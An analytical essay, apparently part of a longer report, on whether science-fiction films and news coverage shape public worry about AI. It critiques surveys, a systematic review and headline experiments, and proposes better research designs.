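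Even so, someone can oppose a weapon without fearing AI. A soldier, for example, might oppose autonomous weapons because nobody would be responsible for their mistakes. The films and the campaigners also agree on a danger that many experts take seriously, so a viewer who became more opposed to the weapons was not necessarily misled.

Experiments have tested frightening texts more often than frightening films. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) presented AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box, partly with pictures from films, and Pintér reports that this affected whether people supported AI. That experiment tested how an argument was presented, whereas viewers of *The Terminator* get a story without an argument. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares people's views before and after reading, and one set of its texts is articles about severe, large-scale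 dangers from AI. Repeating that study with a hostile-machine film instead of the articles, and an unrelated thriller for comparison, would directly test whether fiction makes people more afraid of AI. Pintér's review describes no such experiment.

### What comes to mind and what people expect

If availability affects people's judgment, the ideas about AI they have heard of most often should also seem the most likely to come true. The British survey by Cave and colleagues allows a rough check. Respondents reported which of eight hopes and fears about AI they had come across. They also scored each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and rated its likelihood on a similar scale. In the table, the three lowest scores count as "concerned" or "unlikely", and the three highest as "excited" or "likely".

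| Idea | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Immortality | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Gratification | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Dominance | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Inhumanity | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |
| Uprising | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Alienation | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Obsolescence | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The more people had heard of an idea, the more people thought it likely (a correlation of about 0.8 across the eight ideas). Availability could explain this, but so could people hearing mostly about things that are already under way, such as voice assistants and military drones. The better-known ideas were no more worrying than the others (a correlation of about zero).

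The 45% figure for concern about an uprising may not reflect the influence of films like *The Terminator*, because people were judging the statement "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which mentions no rebellion or hostility. Someone could worry about that after reading Butler, or after a bad experience with a bank's computer system. People were also more concerned about obsolescence, the fear of being replaced at work and in relationships, than about an uprising, and obsolescence is a much less cinematic fear.

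Cave and colleagues didn't ask what people had watched, so their survey can't connect these worries with films. In the survey, 622 people explained how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter mentioned robots and 7.7% expressed anxiety, some with a single word such as "creepy". Only 14 people (2%) mentioned fiction. The film they named most often was *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because of its title. It had six mentions, and *The Terminator* had two.

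Fiction comes up far more often when interviewers ask people to imagine the future. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT's release and half after. None were studying science or engineering, and most didn't like science fiction, but 50 of the 60 mentioned it without prompting. One, asked to describe a very negative future, answered "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

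The interviewers asked separately what students could imagine and what they expected, and the answers were quite different. More than half said that a negative future was easier to describe. Their good futures tended to be vague or to involve only small improvements, such as slightly better vacuum cleaners. But most didn't expect the disasters they could picture. They thought the films exaggerated real problems, and those who considered a machine takeover possible usually placed it 100 to 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films and become more positive about AI.

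Availability requires two steps. A vivid example comes easily to mind, and the person takes this ease as a sign that the event is likely. These interviews support the first step much better than the second. People seem able to discount an image when they know it comes from a film, at least when an interviewer gives them time to think. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, then said on reflection that she didn't expect anything like them. A pollster taking a quick answer might have recorded only her first thought.

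The sample was too small, young and educated to show how common any of this is. The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release also relied less on films and more on their own experience with AI, which suggests that the older surveys may be out of date. In 2010 or 2015 few people had spoken to a capable machine, and they often knew robots only from films.

Jenny Kitzinger, a communication scholar, questions why researchers blame fiction at all. She and Emma Hughes studied 20 British focus groups that discussed technologies such as genetically modified crops and stem cells. People often mentioned science fiction, but frequently as a joke or as shorthand for a worry they already had. Pintér summarises Kitzinger's later argument that science fiction serves scientists as an "alibi", because if fears come from films, nobody has to answer them. The House of Lords witnesses who blamed Hollywood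 for the public's view of AI are an example. Kitzinger's argument is a reason to ask for evidence before dismissing a worry because it resembles a plot, though it doesn't show that films are harmless.

### A review of nine studies

Bo and colleagues reached a much firmer conclusion than any of this evidence supports. In their systematic review, published online in December 2024, they write that negative portrayals in science fiction and fantasy "significantly increase fear and anxiety towards AI", especially among the young. A systematic review is supposed to find all the relevant studies by fixed rules and weigh them together, so readers tend to trust it more than a single study. This one narrowed 1,650 search results to eight or nine studies (the article gives both numbers).

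None of the nine works in the review is a randomised experiment on whether fiction frightens people, and several include no data on audiences. Cave and Dihal classified the hopes and fears in stories. Curran and colleagues compared 292 Chinese and American news articles about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Although the review's rules allowed only journal articles, it includes a philosophy book by David Gunkel. Burton and colleagues described how to teach AI ethics with science fiction, and the figures the review takes from their paper measure how much students liked the course and how well they learned from it.

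The review also counts one result twice. It credits a 2011 paper on the ethics of robotics by Łichocki and colleagues with finding that 26% of people had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI, but that figure comes from Liang and Lee's 2017 article. Their correlation of 0.06 is the only figure in the review's summary table that measures how closely viewing and fear are related.

The claim about young people is weaker still. Bo and colleagues support it with the ethics course and the AlphaGo articles, but the course had no older group to compare the students with, and the newspaper articles provide no evidence about age differences.

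The search favoured studies that found negative effects, because its terms included "Impact of Negative Stereotypes" and "Effects of Derogatory Stereotypes". A study that found a story made a robot seem less eerie would be unlikely to use such phrases. Mara and Appel's experiment was published in English, in a journal and within the search's date range, but it isn't among the nine. The survey by Riek and colleagues isn't either, though it would have been excluded anyway because it was a workshop paper, not a journal article.

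Negative portrayals may increase fear, but these nine studies can't show that they do, and the one relevant correlation among them is close to zero. Pintér's later review covers more of the research and finds that science fiction's effect on the public is complex and depends heavily on context. Bo and colleagues themselves rate most of the nine studies as medium quality in their discussion section and call the relationship "not straightforward".

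## Does public worry follow the news?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and their unease grew in 2023 while coverage of AI was also growing. ChatGPT had arrived shortly before and could have contributed to both increases, which makes the timing weaker evidence that the coverage caused the unease. In experiments, headlines about catastrophe make people rate AI as slightly more dangerous.

### What Americans say

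AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

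Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that recruited people at random. Each found more people negative about AI than positive. The size of the positive group depended on the question, so people can quote the figure that suits their argument. The Pew Research Center asked whether people were more concerned or more excited, and 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned, and 37% chose "equally". Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 34% expected more good.

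Answers about the pace of AI depend less on wording. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% said too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64%, even though Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it. A Fox News poll about the use of AI, rather than its development, found 60%, and YouGov (2026) found 71% on one of two similar questions it asked in May.

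### One fear in several wordings

Wording matters far more when the question is about extinction, because it is easier to agree that something could happen someday than to worry that it will. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would wipe out humanity, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In November, 43% were. But iHeart's *Poll* (2023) reported an August YouGov poll of registered voters in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI "could someday" threaten the existence of the human race.

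The polls of 2026 differ in the same way. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction in a survey of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Both figures can be right, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has good reason to be concerned and would still call it unlikely.

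In Jain's poll, voters who expected AI to end humanity were apparently not much more likely than others to treat it as a political priority. Only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI that high, or one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, about one in eighteen ranked AI in their top two. These fractions are rough because the poll's percentages are rounded.

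Other fears are more common than fear of extinction:

- **Misuse.** When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so.
- **Jobs.** Seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from March. Fewer feared for themselves. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.
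- **Misinformation.** In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation, and 41% that a technology would end the human race.

The headline "most people fear AI" could refer to any of these. Only the fear of autonomous machines resembles the plot of *The Terminator*, and it ranked second, behind the fear of other people.

### Agenda-setting and framing

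Communication researchers distinguish two ways news could produce such worries. The first is agenda-setting, in which heavy coverage of a subject makes people consider it more important. In the classic study, published in 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw surveyed undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' ranking of the issues by importance closely matched the ranking by amount of news coverage.

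A framing effect is a change in people's judgement caused by the angle of the coverage. If one newspaper runs a full page on chatbots as a danger to children and another runs a full page on them as cheap tutors, agenda-setting theory predicts that both sets of readers will think chatbots matter more. Framing theory predicts that the first set will become more hostile to chatbots and the second less hostile.

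The evidence for agenda-setting is thin in the case of AI. Popular news sites published far more about AI after ChatGPT's release, but it remained a minor public concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, who ranked AI below war, unemployment, climate change and mental health in importance. This doesn't refute agenda-setting, because AI may not have been a concern at all before it rose to near the bottom of the list, and war and the economy may still have received much more coverage. Testing this would require the same ranking from before 2022 and a count of how much coverage each problem got.

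Framing is easier to study because an experimenter can change the angle and keep everything else constant. But most experiments leave out the competing angles that real readers encounter, such as a colleague's praise for a chatbot on the same day as a frightening article. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined software analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals. They describe "framing contests", in which professionals, users and journalists each promote their own way of understanding AI.

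### Five frightening headlines

The largest experiments are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, as critics of the AI industry often complain. They ran three online studies between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second study.

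The experiment had four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the prose the same across topics.

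Participants then rated the dangers in up to three ways: whether AI will or can cause a harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how significant it would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed these ratings compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
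| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, about three or four would still have P below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so they adjusted their P values upward.

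The first two rows are good evidence that frightening headlines have an effect. The effect is small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and it may fade, since Hoes and Gilardi measured it in the same survey in which people read the headlines. As they acknowledge, the question also mixed beliefs about what AI can do with worry about it. Someone who has just read that AI could escape human control may agree that it is capable of this without expecting it to happen or worrying about it. "Concern" in their summary is therefore closer to a belief about what AI can do than to fear.

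Only the second study's result of −0.42 supports the complaint about distraction, since it suggests that people who had read about extinction considered present harms less significant. The third study was larger and didn't reproduce this result. Its margin of error, based on the published figures, was about 0.3 points either way, so the true change was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, and a decrease as large as the second study's is unlikely. If anything, headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of immediate harm as well, perhaps because the headlines made it seem more powerful in general.

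In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. Five headlines about the end of the world didn't change that order. But the experiments don't show how such headlines affect governments or research funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings about extinction could still shift money, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms, even if ordinary readers can worry about both.

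Trippenbach and colleagues, who campaign to get the public to demand regulation, tested which messages would move people to act. They expected messages about extinction to work badly, partly because people avoid reminders of death. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This is consistent with Jain's finding that voters could believe in extinction without making AI a priority. It doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because a message can change what people believe about AI without getting them to act.

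Experiments of this kind are still a small part of the research. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% used ordinary surveys, 12.4% used survey experiments and 3.2% analysed news media.

### Which changed first?

Outside the laboratory, the obvious test is whether public worry changes when the news does. In December 2022, 38% of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*. The Pew Research Center reported that the figure had risen to 52% by August 2023, and it was 52% again in June 2026. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, also describes a sudden change between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little movement since.

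Coverage multiplied in the same months and used more language about danger. The polls are too far apart to show whether coverage or opinion changed first. They also can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves. ChatGPT could have changed both coverage and opinion even if the coverage influenced no one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about critics' claim that talk of extinction attracted investment to AI. It says ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, which then led to the talk.

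Worry rose by 16 points among Americans who were very familiar with AI and by 19 points among those who were slightly familiar. The very familiar were also less worried at both dates (47% against 58% in August 2023). These results don't fit a simple explanation based on news either. If reading about AI was what frightened people, we might expect worry to be higher, and to have risen more, among those who knew most about it. The comparison is inexact because some people will have moved from one group to the other between the two dates.

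A more specific test came in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and newspapers reported it widely. In Britain, YouGov (2023) found that the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival had jumped by 10 points after six years of tracking. In the United States, concern about AI ending the human race did not rise between April and November. This may be because the British series began long before ChatGPT, while the American one began days after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, when many people may already have become alarmed.

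Later headlines seem to have added little to public worry. Warnings about humanity's future were on the front pages in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. That week, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18% of Britons thought first of human survival when AI came up, while half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. Those figures had hardly changed since YouGov last asked.

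Opinion has shifted again more recently, though not on every measure at once. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%. A series of warnings about rogue AI agents followed, but in September Quinnipiac found the share was 53%. The warnings therefore did not make people expect more harm in their own lives, though they may have affected fears about survival. No count of news articles uses the same rule across the whole period, so nobody can say whether coverage became more negative before opinion did.

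The clearest recent change has been among American liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This fits poorly with the idea that people absorb the fears in their newspapers because, at least until late 2024, right-leaning outlets devoted a larger share of their articles on AI harms to extinction and loss of control than left-leaning outlets did.

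Party loyalty is a better explanation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has opposed slowing down AI because China might gain an advantage. A Clearer Thinking study using data from October 2025 found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. In YouGov's poll at the end of May 2026, Democrats were only five points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll that September, the gap was 22 points (76% against 54%). The questions differed, but the wider gap suggests that people have begun to take their view of AI from their party.

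### Do countries with gloomier news worry more?

Coverage and opinion do match across regions. In Piper and Pearman's study, the share of AI articles that were negative was more than twice as high in North American newspapers as in the Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in North America and Europe expect less of AI and are more sceptical of it, while Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic. Ipsos's 2026 survey similarly finds more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

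But with only four regions, the one with the gloomiest newspapers would have a one in four chance of being the most worried even if worry had nothing to do with coverage. Also, the Chinese articles in the study were in English, so their cheerful tone can hardly explain what most people in China think.

Regions differ in many other ways that could affect how much people worry. Southeast Asians also trust their own governments most to regulate AI. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* connects excitement about AI with people's economic outlook. In a country where most people expect to be better off in ten years, a new technology probably looks like part of the improvement. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the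 future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West."

Ipsos found in 2026 that nervousness and excitement about AI were almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often felt both. A country can therefore score high on nervousness without being hostile to AI.

### Other reasons to worry

Gallup's paradox suggests that personal use might increase worry instead of reducing it. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of Americans who used AI tools often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Use and worry have also grown together. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who used AI daily in their private lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, during the year in which Quinnipiac recorded its 11-point rise. A person who sees a chatbot do an hour of their work in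 a minute can tell that it is powerful without reading the news. But frequent users probably also read more about AI, and the surveys can't separate the effect of using it from the effect of reading about it.

Fear for jobs could explain why views of AI worsened most among young adults in Gallup's survey, since they have most of their careers ahead of them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans expected job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. This is what we would expect if people had learned about the danger second-hand. If the 41% in Annenberg's survey grows mainly in offices that have introduced AI, direct experience will be a better explanation than second-hand accounts.

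**Distrust** is widespread. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in AP-NORC's poll 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. People can think the technology harmless and still fear what its owners will do with it, which would fit the finding that people fear misuse more than autonomous machines. But distrust explains the level of worry better than it explains the recent rise in worry. Fox News found that 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that had hardly changed since 2023.

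Real incidents can move people more than warnings do. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letter, the statement on extinction and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides connected with chatbots. Most people learned of these deaths from the news, so the effect depended on coverage. But a complaint about alarmism applies only when a newspaper frightens its readers by speculating about a robot uprising, not when it does so by reporting a death.

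**Journalists may also follow opinion.** Editors can see which articles people read, so public worry gives them a reason to publish more about danger. Sometimes journalists report on the worry itself. The Associated Press helped run the poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, then distributed an article about it to newspapers. A count of negative coverage could include that article, even though the opinion came first.

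These explanations overlap, but each predicts something that the others don't:

| Main cause of worry | What researchers should then find |
|---|---|
| News coverage | Worry rises after alarming coverage, mostly among people who saw it |
| Personal use | Worry changes when people start using AI, whatever they read |
| Fear for jobs | Worry rises first in occupations where employers introduce AI |
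| Distrust | People lose trust in companies or government before they become worried |
| Real incidents | Worry depends on how serious an incident is, more than on how much coverage it gets |
| Journalists following opinion | Worry rises before coverage darkens |

To test the order of events, researchers could ask the same question every month, count news articles by a constant rule, and estimate

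worry next month = *a* + *b* × worry this month + *c* × alarming coverage this month

If *c* is clearly above zero, coverage predicts worry beyond what past worry already predicts. Swapping worry and coverage tests whether journalists follow the public. Separate polls of 1,000 people would be too imprecise for this, because the effects are probably smaller than each poll's margin of error of about three points. Repeated interviews with the same people would be more precise, and could record who had started using AI, lost a job or changed newspapers.

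Even then, an event such as ChatGPT's release could drive both coverage and worry, with coverage reacting faster. An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could pay people to read a newspaper for several months, randomly assigning some to one with anxious coverage of AI and others to one with calm coverage, and compare their worries at the end. This would cost far more than showing people five headlines, but it would test the influence of news as people normally read it.
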